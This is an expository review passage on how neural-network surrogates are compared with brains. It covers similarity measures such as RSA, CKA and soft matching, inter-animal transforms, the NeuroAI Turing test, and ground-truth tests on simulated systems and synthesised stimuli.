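Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without fitting any weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how different the network's two responses are, often as one minus their correlation. They do the same for the brain, then correlate the two sets of differences to get a score. The score is higher if the network and the brain both respond similarly to two faces and differently to a face and a chair.

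Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between stimuli, but uses dot products. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), Han, Poggio and Cheung define it as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where *X* and *Y* hold the two systems' responses, with one row per stimulus and each column centred on zero. The double bars with an *F* mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

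CKA can be well below 1 even when regression is perfect. Suppose two uncorrelated signals have equal strength in a network, but one is three times as large as the other in the brain. Regression can predict the brain's responses perfectly from the network's, and the network's from the brain's. But CKA is (9 + 1)/(√2 × √82), or about 0.78, because the brain's responses depend mostly on one signal while the network's depend equally on both.

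Neither RSA nor CKA shows which units carry a signal. Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that both treat a rotated set of units as equivalent to the original. For example, many units in the first layer of an image network detect edges, and a random rotation destroys most of these edge detectors without changing the score.

One-to-one matching avoids this by pairing each unit with a single partner, choosing the pairs that make the total match as good as possible. It requires two systems of the same size. Khosla and Williams extended it to unequal sizes by letting units split their match among several partners. Their soft matching score is

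$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_j),$$

where *Pᵢⱼ* is the share of the match assigned to unit *i* in one system and unit *j* in the other. Every unit in a system must receive the same total share, so none can sit out.

That condition prevents large networks from matching everything. For example, two uncorrelated networks of three units each could be compared with a third network that contains copies of all six units. If each unit in a small network is paired with its best match in the large one, both small networks match the large one perfectly, despite having nothing in common. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one, because half the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

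| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Each neuron with a weighted sum of units | Any invertible linear remixing of the units (only approximately for ridge regression) |
| RSA and linear CKA | Relations between responses to different stimuli | Rotating the units, or scaling all of them equally |
| Soft matching score | Individual units with individual neurons | Reordering the units, or scaling any of them |

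Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether trained networks match unit by unit or only in the overall geometry of their responses. They compared pairs of image networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training set, and gradually rotated the responses of one network in each pair. The matching score fell as the rotation increased. If the choice of units were arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference on average.

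They also applied it to fMRI responses from four people who had viewed 1,000 images. Linear prediction scores barely differed between two convolutional networks and two transformers, or between the brain's object-recognition pathway and two other visual pathways. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the object-recognition pathway better than the transformers did, and the networks matched that pathway better than the other two. This fits expectations, but four networks are a small sample. The comparison also matched units with voxels, so it is weak evidence about the tuning of single neurons in the brain.

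### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can change which network looks most brain-like. According to figures cited in *Contravariance Theory*, ridge scores across a collection of models correlate at 0.73 with RSA scores and 0.67 with CKA scores, while RSA and CKA scores correlate at 0.64. Even the two closest measures share only about half their variation. Yamins and Nayebi offer two explanations. Networks may differ in features irrelevant to the task, which a regression can ignore but RSA includes. Electrodes may also sample some kinds of neuron more than others, which distorts the relations between stimuli.

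Agreement can also be misleading. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both.

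The two groups of networks differed internally, although someone relying on RSA or CKA would have concluded that they worked alike. Units in the specialised networks responded more selectively, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images, averaging 28.2% against 31.8% for the others.

Bertram and colleagues propose an additional measure that treats each neuron as a point, places neurons with similar responses near each other, and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds. The score fell from 0.958 to 0.502 when the units specialised. A large fall is unsurprising, since the extra objective was designed to make the points cluster. They don't claim that the measure identifies causal circuits. They did not test soft matching, but it should also detect a change in what individual units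 respond to.

In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of neurons was enough to bring most scores near their maximum. A comparison can therefore produce a high score without testing what most neurons in an area do.

Small samples also cause errors. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compares two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of the same animal. The CKA between them should be 1 on average. The usual estimators gave values far below 1, while a corrected estimator came close to 1 even with few neurons. With the correction, the CKA between different animals was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT.

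*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA can also be spuriously high, depending on the number of features per stimulus. A debiased version exists, but *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points to several studies of models and brains that don't specify whether they used it.

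### Using animals to choose the mapping

A measure can also be too strict. If the neurons of two healthy monkeys can't be matched one to one, a model's failure on the same test is weak evidence against the model. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, therefore propose using comparisons between animals to set how strict the test should be. Cao and Yamins are co-authors, and the proposal turns their demand for a shared rule of translation into a procedure.

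Thobani and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class (IATC) as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. One-to-one pairings, for example, are stricter than weighted sums, because every pairing is a weighted sum with a single non-zero weight. After identifying the class for a brain area, researchers use it to map between the model and each animal in both directions, as they would between two animals.

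Ideally, finding the class would mean searching all possible functions, with far more data than anyone has. Thobani and colleagues instead compared several familiar methods and one new one. They started with a population of artificial networks in which they could record every unit.

#### Zippering

The networks all used a version of AlexNet (an early convolutional network) that predicts mouse visual cortex well. They differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Each unit applied softplus to its weighted sum of inputs, and then noise resembling the variability of spikes. The researchers fitted mappings between networks on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000.

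Ridge regression predicted the units' outputs with only moderate accuracy in the middle layers. But the networks' weighted sums, taken before softplus, were close to linearly related at every layer. The nonlinearity weakened this linear relationship, and the next layer's weighted sums restored it. The researchers named this alternation zippering. Yamins and Nayebi's later theorems give conditions under which agreement should spread between layers in this way.

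A nonlinearity can turn a linear relation between two units into a nonlinear one. Suppose that, for three images, a unit in one network has sums of −2, 0 and 2, and a unit in another has sums of 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying by −1 converts one set into the other. After softplus, the outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 for the first unit and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 for the second, and no straight line passes through the three pairs of outputs.

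The new method, the zippering transform, handles this in three steps:

1. Undo softplus in the source network, using *z* = ln(*eʸ* − 1) for each output *y*.
2. Apply a fitted linear mapping to predict the target network's sums.
3. Apply softplus to those sums to predict the target's outputs.

The three-step mapping was much more accurate than ridge regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns to do the same mapping was not much better, which suggests that the three steps captured nearly all the predictable relation between the networks.

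Nobody knows the exact nonlinearity of a real neuron, so Thobani and colleagues also made an approximate version. It first applies a power transformation that makes the distribution of each neuron's responses closer to a bell curve, and uses an exponential function in the last step. In the artificial networks, the approximate version also did better than ridge regression, but by less than the exact version.

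#### Accuracy and specificity

An accurate mapping could still be too flexible, for example if it made V1 look like V4. Thobani and colleagues measured specificity with the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between one subject's responses in an area and other subjects' responses in the same area, and *b* is the average dissimilarity to responses in different areas. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, the score is 0.75. A very strict method might find everything dissimilar, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.9, and score only 0.22.

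In the artificial population, the exact zippering transform had the highest specificity, ahead of ridge regression, RSA and soft matching. The seven-layer mapping was about as accurate but less specific, because it made different layers look more alike. Soft matching was less accurate and less specific than ridge regression.

The mouse data came from six visual areas in 31 animals, with 118 stimuli each shown 50 times. Approximate zippering was best at predicting one mouse's responses from the others', followed by ridge regression and then soft matching, which was also less specific than the other two. Thobani and colleagues take this as a hint that neurons' nonlinearities affect how one mouse's responses relate to another's. It is only a hint because firing rates are skewed and can't be negative, so a method that allows for this might predict them better whatever the underlying circuit.

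The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 images in seven visual areas. Ridge regression was the most accurate and the most specific. Zippering came close but did not improve on it, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many neurons for their nonlinearities to show. Regressions that favoured fewer non-zero weights did worse than ridge regression on both measures.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that accuracy and specificity need not conflict. Their results do refute the view that a stricter method is always more specific. But the agreement between accuracy and specificity is partly built into the silhouette score. Whenever *b* exceeds *a*, the score equals 1 − *a*/*b*, which rises as same-area predictions improve. A method with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05 scores 0.8, more than the 0.75 above, although different areas are almost identical by that method. The seven-layer mapping's lower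 score shows that the measure doesn't reward accuracy alone.

Specificity here also means telling one brain area or layer from another. But a method could separate V1 from V4 perfectly and still be unable to distinguish rival accounts of the *same* area, such as the relay and the loop, and researchers need to distinguish those to identify a mechanism.

Mapping in both directions helped to separate models. Thobani and colleagues examined topographic networks, whose training encourages nearby units to respond alike, as nearby neurons in visual cortex often do. Topographic and ordinary networks predicted human fMRI responses almost equally well. Predicting the networks from the fMRI responses strongly favoured a moderate degree of topography, which agrees with earlier evidence from one-to-one matching and from the layout of visual cortex. However, units that respond alike may be easier to predict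 simply because they span fewer dimensions, so the reverse score again needs caution.

The method has limits that more data could reduce. The differences between random seeds may not resemble those between real animals, and the researchers could not correct for noise in the brain responses they used as predictors. They suspect that the true class lies between soft matching and ridge regression, and that it includes a nonlinearity and restricts weighted sums to small groups of neurons.

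### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Differences between animals can also set the standard a model must meet. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from one another, in both behaviour and internal responses. Researchers choose a distance measure, then calculate it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger on a chosen summary, such as the median.

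Some models of single brain areas come close to passing this test, but no model of a whole brain does. Feather and colleagues report that a feedforward network based on ResNet-18 reached about 90% of the consistency between animals on a standard set of macaque IT recordings. They give similar figures for the best models of human visual responses to natural images and of mouse visual cortex. The best models of the rodent entorhinal cortex also come close. Models fall far short in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, and RSA shows that they also fall clearly short for human fMRI responses to sounds.

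The 90% figure for IT is compatible with Mineault's observation that networks explain only about half the variance there, because one monkey's responses don't perfectly predict another's either. By Cao and Yamins's figures, a network that explains about half the variance reaches nearly 90% of the correlation between two monkeys. Feather and colleagues conclude that this benchmark leaves little room for improvement and that the field needs harder ones.

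Whether a model passes also depends on the measure, as Feather and colleagues accept when they say that each measure defines its own test. A network that comes close on forward regression, where its units predict the neurons, may fail badly when the neurons also have to predict its units, because Muzellec and Kar found that monkeys' neurons predict each other about equally well in both directions. On corrected CKA, a model of IT would have to score only about 0.3, because two animals score about that when compared with each other. Low agreement between animals makes the test easier to pass, whether it comes from real differences or from poor measurement.

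The number of animals also matters. Many monkey experiments use two, which gives one distance between the animals and two between the model and an animal. A rank test on three numbers can't produce a *p*-value below 1/3, so it can never find the model significantly different. With three animals, the smallest possible one-sided value is 1/20, still not below the usual threshold of 0.05. In such small studies, the conclusion depends entirely on comparing medians or means. Researchers could set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require evidence that the model's gap is smaller.

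A passing result also applies only to the conditions measured. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from IT while two monkeys either passively viewed images or discriminated the objects in the same images. The 38 networks they tested predicted the neurons' responses modestly but significantly less well during the active task, and the drop was larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. A model that resembles a typical monkey during passive viewing may therefore resemble one less closely during a task.

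A model with the wrong wiring could pass Feather and colleagues' test, which they argue assesses models at the level of algorithms. If every animal in a population has the loop circuit and researchers record only its settled activity, a relay would be indistinguishable from the animals on every measure in this section, including one-to-one matching.

But the definition allows conditions other than pictures and sounds. Researchers could record from each animal both normally and with its feedback silenced, do the same to the model, and include both conditions in the comparison. The relay would then fail the comparison, because silencing feedback changes only the loop's response.

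## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

The equations of the relay and the loop are known, so it is easy to tell when a method has confused the two. Researchers can't check a method this way on a brain area, because its equations are unknown. In a ground-truth test, they therefore replace the brain with a system they already understand, analyse it as they would analyse a brain, and compare their conclusions with its known mechanism.

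### A microprocessor as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had already photographed the chip and traced its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record the state of every transistor and remove any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

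Jonas and Kording (2017) removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. A neuroscientist who found brain cells needed only for Donkey Kong might call them Donkey Kong cells. But the transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers, and no part of the chip is devoted to any game.

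Other methods did little better. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none had a direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal's future, found some real influences between parts of the chip. But it missed an obvious one in Pitfall, from the accumulator (where the chip keeps results) to the other registers.

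The lesion results warn that an intervention may reveal little about mechanism when it isn't designed to test rival hypotheses. A cut can distinguish the relay from the loop because it would affect the two circuits differently. Jonas and Kording removed parts of the chip without such hypotheses to compare, while the chip was doing many things at once. They suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

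### Can a prediction score identify a network?

*System identification of neural systems* tests surrogates directly, whereas Jonas and Kording did not fit one to the chip. Han, Poggio and Cheung used each of six image networks in turn as a stand-in for the brain, with all six architectures as candidate models of it. Three were feedforward convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). The others were the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across patches of the image and combining features within each patch.

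The test conditions were more favourable than those of any real experiment. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target and had been trained on the same photographs, so the two usually differed only in their random starting weights. For the MLP-Mixer, the matching candidate was the target network itself. The responses contained no noise. The researchers also sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, whereas they estimate that the coverage typical of monkey recordings would correspond to 1 to 200 units.

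They used the 3,200 images of synthetic objects that Brain-Score uses to compare networks with V4 and IT. They scored each candidate by ridge regression from its best layer.

The right architecture ranked first for most target layers, but a wrong one ranked first for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, the target was the feedforward ResNet18, but the recurrent CORnet-S ranked first under regression. A neuroscientist relying on that ranking would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. In 2019, Kar and colleagues argued for recurrence in the primate visual system partly on the grounds that recurrent networks predicted it better.

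Confusing a recurrent network with ResNet18 is understandable. A recurrent network that runs for a few steps behaves like a deeper feedforward network whose layers share their weights, and theorists had already pointed out that ResNets closely resemble such networks. But ResNet18's layers don't share weights, and that difference matters for predicting what cutting the feedback would do.

CKA, which compares the relations between responses to different stimuli, did better. It gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, but some wrong architectures came close, even when the right candidate was the target network itself. The margins grew when Han and colleagues included every unit in the target layer, so more complete recordings should help.

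#### The identifiability index

To measure how well a score separates right from wrong candidates, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where *s* with the subscript "right" is the score of the correct architecture and the barred *s* is the average score of the others. If the correct architecture scores 0.9 and the others average 0.8, the index is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06. If the others average 0.3, it is 0.5. An index of zero means that the correct architecture does no better than the average wrong one.

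The index averages over the wrong candidates, so it can be positive even when one of them outscores the correct one. Suppose the correct architecture scores 0.9, one rival scores 0.92 and the other four score 0.7. The rivals average 0.744, so the index is about 0.09. That is higher than in the first example, even though a wrong network ranks first here. The index measures how much a score depends on architecture in general, so a researcher who wants to identify a mechanism also needs to know the closest rival's score.

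The index depended heavily on the images. Pictures of textures and noise gave lower values than synthetic objects or photographs for every target, even in early layers. Brain-Score uses such pictures to compare networks with V1 and V2, so its rankings for those areas may be especially poor guides to architecture. Part of the difference may be due to sample size, since there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each other kind. Photographs from the web gave values at least as high as the ImageNet photographs on which the networks had trained, and often higher. The index also rose with depth, so later layers were easier to identify than early ones.

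#### When the right network is not on the list

No candidate model of a brain area has exactly the right architecture, but neuroscientists can still ask whether the brain works more like one broad class of network than another. Han and colleagues simulated this situation using 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers as candidates, and two convolutional networks and a transformer as targets. They excluded the targets' exact architectures from the candidates.

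The two classes did not differ significantly in ten of the target layers for regression and fifteen for CKA. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks in the two classes often overlapped. A study that compares one convolutional network with one transformer could therefore favour either class, depending on which networks the researchers picked. This supports Conwell and colleagues' suspicion about the near-ties they found with human fMRI, since scores could be nearly equal even if the brain closely resembled one of the two classes.

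Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, and sometimes slightly better. The comparison is loose, since neurons and network units may not be equally easy to predict. But a middling score is weak evidence that a network has the wrong architecture if the right architecture would score no higher. The right architecture's score may be limited partly by the nonlinearity that Thobani and colleagues' zippering transform corrects for and ridge regression does not.

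### A simulated zebrafish

Image networks lack much of what makes brains hard to study, such as activity that persists over time and a body that moves. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) instead used a simulated zebrafish larva that another group had built from anatomical and physiological findings. It swims in simulated water, sees through two cameras and, like real larvae, turns to follow moving stripes.

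The researchers modelled 36 units in its brain. Eight units in the early pretectum, a visual area, respond to motion in particular directions. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine information from the two eyes. The late pretectal units drive four command units that control swimming and turning. The researchers simulated four arrangements of moving stripes, using three for fitting and ordinary testing and holding back the fourth as an out-of-distribution test.

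Each model predicted the activity of all 36 units for 256 milliseconds from their starting activity, the visual input, and whether the fish was swimming. An automated search used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write candidate models as computer code, then trained and scored each one. Gemini then revised promising candidates, up to a limit of 500. The prompt included a request for causal rules and a warning that new visual patterns would follow, but the search ranked candidates only by their error on familiar patterns.

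The researchers ran the search twice. The second time, they told the language model which early pretectal units connect to which late ones, but not whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory or how strong it was. The prompt also described the three groups of units, what each group depended on, and how swimming affected them, so it contained more than a wiring diagram. For example, it ruled out connections among the late pretectal units.

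Lueckmann and colleagues could then compare each model's connections with the real ones. They calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every unit one millisecond later, and put these effects in a 36-by-36 table. The connectivity error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the model's table and the true one, so zero means a perfect match. The prediction errors below are average absolute errors for activity that ranges from 0 to 1.

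| Model | Prediction error, familiar conditions | Prediction error, held-out condition | Connectivity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without structural information | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Best with structural information | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Median of top 50 without it | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
| Median of top 50 with it | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

The best unconstrained model was almost perfect on familiar conditions, but its error was about 2,800 times as large on the held-out one. It had largely missed the connections from the early to the late pretectum. Its late pretectal units drove one another instead, so it relied on memory, whereas the real circuit relied on vision. When the researchers started every unit at full activity and removed the visual input, the model's activity oscillated, while the real circuit's decayed smoothly.

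The best constrained model recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. Some of its advantage came directly from the prompt, which excluded the false connections that the other model used. But the prompt didn't give the signs or strengths, so the model must have learned those from the activity.

Lueckmann and colleagues treat a low error on held-out conditions as a strong sign that a model has found the right mechanism. Their results support this when comparing the constrained and unconstrained groups, but less so within the unconstrained group. Among the top 50 unconstrained models, held-out errors varied widely, with the middle half between about 0.006 and 0.023, but connectivity errors varied much less, with the middle half between 7.55 and 7.73. The model with the best score on familiar conditions was unusually bad at generalising.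 Some of the others therefore generalised far better but had nearly as much of the wiring wrong.

The simulation also shows that a correct mechanism can predict poorly when its input is missing. The researchers tested the true circuit alongside the other models but withheld the visual input. Its activity died away, and it predicted worse than a rule that every unit would keep its current value. With the input restored, its error fell to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. In a real brain, much of an area's input comes from neurons that nobody has recorded, so the best predictor may be a model that compensates for missing input with false connections.

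### Recovering hidden states but not their dynamics

A surrogate can also contain the right information without following the right rule. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested for this with the equations for the squid's nerve fibre. Those equations have three hidden variables, or gates, called *n*, *m* and *h*, which control the flow of potassium and sodium. Each gate *x* moves towards a target that depends on the voltage *V*:

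$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x_\infty(V) - x}{\tau_x(V)} .$$

Here *x*∞ is the gate's target value and τ sets how slowly the gate approaches it. The *m* gate, which starts the spike, is by far the fastest.

The researchers trained models on simulated currents and voltages but gave them no data on the gates. Some of the data imitated voltage clamp, the technique Hodgkin and Huxley used, in which the experimenter fixes the voltage and measures the resulting current. The models had between one and six hidden variables. Their prediction error became consistent across training runs once they had three, the true number of gates.

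After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a decoder that estimated the gates from a model's hidden variables and the voltage. Under voltage clamp, it recovered *m* with an *R*² above 0.99. They then calculated how fast the decoded gate would change as the model ran and compared this with the rate given by the true equation. For models with three, five and six hidden variables, the *R*² for the rate was only 0.27, 0.30 and 0.11.

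The researchers checked that their test could be passed by applying it to the true gates after recoding them in ways that lost no information. These controls scored 0.995 and 0.970, so the low scores are due to the models and their decoders.

The voltage alone predicted *m* with an *R*² of 0.976, because the gate is so fast that it stays close to its target. The decoding score was therefore less impressive than it looked. The gate's speed also magnifies the effect of small decoding errors on its calculated rate of change. If the decoded gate is off by 0.01, the equation gives a rate that is off by 0.01/τ, which is 0.002 per millisecond when τ is 5 milliseconds but 0.1 per millisecond when τ is 0.1 milliseconds. The model's own rule of motion can also be wrong, and the two errors may cancel or add up, so models with almost identical decoding scores can have very different dynamics.

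Zang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and decoders they tested, but the gap appeared in more than one design. S4D, a general-purpose sequence model and the best predictor in the study, reached an *R*² of 0.993 for the value of *m* and 0.41 for its speed.

Another comparison used two versions of a method that searches for simple equations, only one of which received the experimenter's command as an input. On new kinds of experiment, the gates could be decoded about equally well from both, with *R*² values of 0.735 and 0.740. On a test of rates of change under voltage clamp, the version that received the command scored 0.63, while the other scored −0.12, which is worse than always guessing the average.

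Decoding a variable from a model is not enough to show that the model has captured how the brain computes it. Neuroscientists often make this inference, and in this study it would have been wrong for most of the models. To show that a surrogate runs the same algorithm as its target, researchers also need to test how the decoded values change, preferably during an intervention.

### Recording only some of the neurons

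In the tests described so far, the researchers could see every unit or sample thousands of them. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, examined what happens when researchers can see only a few. They simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input, as an animal must when it weighs evidence over several seconds.

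One circuit was a line attractor, which works like the loop, with feedback tuned so that activity hardly decays. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its signal to the next and no stage excites itself. The chain retains an input only for as long as the signal takes to travel along it.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a small model with five hidden variables. Both fits were excellent. In both models, activity along one direction decayed at least 64 times more slowly than along any other, and a factor of two is usually enough to identify a line attractor. Both models were therefore line attractors, although the real chain had no such slow direction.

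The error arises because a small model cannot contain a long chain. If each neuron's own activity fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a chain of 1,000 neurons can hold a signal for about ten seconds, but a chain of five can hold it for only about 50 milliseconds. A five-variable model can match the longer memory only through feedback. For example, if one variable excites itself with a weight of 0.999, its time constant becomes 10/(1 − 0.999) milliseconds, or ten seconds.

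More recording time does not solve the problem. Qian and colleagues derived the connections that a fitted model would have after an unlimited recording of a linear network driven by noise. When the experimenter records a single neuron at the end of a chain, their formula reduces to

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_1, z_2)}{\mathrm{var}(z_1)} ,$$

where *z*₁ is the recorded neuron's activity, *z*₂ is the activity of the unrecorded neuron that drives it, and *â* is the strength with which the recorded neuron appears to excite itself. In a chain of two neurons, the covariance is one third of the variance, so *â* is 1/3, although neither neuron excites itself. In a chain of 100 neurons, *â* is about 0.91, and activity in the fitted model fades 11 times more slowly than a single neuron's would. The fitted model explains the influence of all the missing neurons as feedback.

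True line attractors, by contrast, still looked like line attractors when the researchers recorded only 5% of the neurons. A good fit that shows a line attractor could therefore come from a true line attractor or a chain. In 2023 Nair and colleagues used this kind of model to argue that a line attractor in the hypothalamus maintains an aggressive state. They may be right, but the fit alone can't exclude a chain.

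Nonlinear networks could be even more misleading. Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, and all recovered the wrong long-term behaviour when most neurons were unrecorded. Many of the fitted models settled into endless cycles that the real network did not have. Adding hidden units for the unrecorded neurons did not fix this. The usual practice of choosing the smallest model that explains enough of the variance makes the problem worse, because a smaller model is even less able to represent a chain.

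How many neurons would be enough depends on the timescale. In a simple model of a circuit with two stable states, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, found that the error in the reconstructed dynamics follows

$$\text{error} \propto \frac{\tau_{\text{latent}}}{\sqrt{N}} ,$$

where *N* is the number of recorded neurons, as long as this is a small part of the circuit, and the τ in the numerator is the timescale of the process under study. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Following a process ten times slower with the same accuracy takes a hundred times as many. Dinc and colleagues conclude that a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a population represents at one moment, but that predicting its activity over seconds may require millions.

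A wiring diagram could reduce the number of neurons researchers need to record. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that, in simulated networks, researchers can infer the activity of unrecorded neurons from a small number of recorded ones only if they know the connections. The number they need to record depends on how many dimensions the network's activity has, not on how many neurons are in the network.

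Qian and colleagues recommend perturbing the neurons directly. If an experimenter pushes activity off a line attractor, the activity should return quickly to the line and stay near where it lands. In a chain, the effect of the push should travel along it and disappear. Nobody yet knows how precisely the experimenter would have to target the neurons to distinguish the two mechanisms. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which recordings that include such interventions determine a model's hidden states up to an affine map.

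### From toy systems to cortex

Researchers learned the most about mechanism when they had complete recordings, knew the system's inputs, and either had the right architecture among their candidates or knew which parts were connected. Researchers studying cortex have much less to work with. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that a primate's V1 contains about 35 million neurons, but electrode experiments generally record a few hundred across several areas. Experimenters control the picture on the screen, but an area such as IT receives its input from other areas, where they record few neurons or none.

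A method's failure on a toy system predicts its failure on a harder one only if the toy system is easier in the respects that matter. Jonas and Kording draw this inference from the chip to the brain, though they warn against careless generalisation. The function of a part is hard to identify in a general-purpose processor, because the same adder serves every program. If parts of the visual cortex are more specialised, lesions there could be more informative than they were in the chip.

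Han and colleagues' test is easier than a real experiment in most respects, but its networks were probably harder to tell apart than rival models of a brain area need be, because all of them had learned the same task from the same photographs. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between architectures on a leaderboard, but a weaker reason to distrust large differences between models based on very different ideas.

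The bias that Qian and colleagues describe probably carries over best to cortex, because it comes from fitting a small model to part of a large circuit, whatever the circuit is made of. The bias produces a false attractor only if the real circuit holds information in something like a chain, but a neuroscientist usually can't rule that out before fitting the model.

Successes on toy systems are harder to generalize to real brains than failures are. The simulated zebrafish has 36 noiseless units, each following a fairly simple equation, and the search could build its models from much the same components. Real neurons may follow rules that no candidate model includes. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested recovery with noisy or incomplete recordings. They expect to have a map of every synapse in a real zebrafish larva whose brain activity is already the basis of a public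 benchmark. With that map, they could test whether knowing the wiring helps as much when the data are imperfect.

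## Tests with new and synthesised stimuli

Researchers can choose which pictures to test a surrogate on, although they don't have the true equations of a visual cortex to check it against. Most scores come from held-out pictures of the same kind as those used for fitting, and this can hide large errors.

Suppose a neuron responds to fine texture, but its surrogate responds to contrast. Photographs with more texture usually have more contrast too. If texture and contrast have a correlation of 0.9 across photographs, the surrogate's predictions will correlate at 0.9 with the neuron's responses, for new photographs as well as old ones. On pictures in which texture and contrast vary independently, the correlation between predictions and responses drops to zero. Gratings, noise and random dots lack many of the correlations found in natural scenes. In the simulated zebrafish, a single new arrangement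 of stripes showed that a model was wrong, although it had been almost perfect on the familiar ones.

Researchers can make the test harder still by using the surrogate to design the stimuli. They search for the image with the highest predicted response. This search tends to find the surrogate's mistakes, because it selects images whose effect the surrogate overestimates as readily as images that really drive the neuron. Similar searches on object-recognition networks find images that look like static to people but that a network confidently labels as an animal. If a real neuron responds strongly to an image designed with its surrogate, the surrogate has passed a test it could easily have failed.

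### Designing images to drive chosen neurons

The search usually starts from random noise and repeats one step:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x),$$

where *x* is the list of pixel values, *f*(*x*) is the predicted response of the chosen neuron, and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇*f* gives the change to each pixel that would raise the prediction fastest. A brain offers no such gradient, so experimenters need a surrogate to compute it.

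Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used this approach in V4 of three macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, which reanalyses their recordings, describes the initial images as 640 grey-scale pictures of computer-rendered objects on natural backgrounds. Bashivan and colleagues fitted a mapping from AlexNet to each recording site and then synthesised two kinds of image. "Stretch" images were meant to drive one site as hard as possible, and the other kind was meant to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet.

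The stretch images drove 68% of the sites beyond their strongest response to any of the initial images, with an average gain of 39%. Driving one site alone was harder. The synthesised images did this better than the initial ones, even for sites that responded to the same part of the screen, but they didn't completely silence the other sites. The surrogate predicted about 89% of the explainable variance for the initial images and 54% for the synthesised ones. The benchmark for "beyond natural" was the strongest response to any of 640 rendered scenes, so a wider search of photographs might have found some that worked as well as the synthesised images.

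"Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful," DiCarlo said in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. He did not claim that controlling neural activity had settled the debate about understanding.

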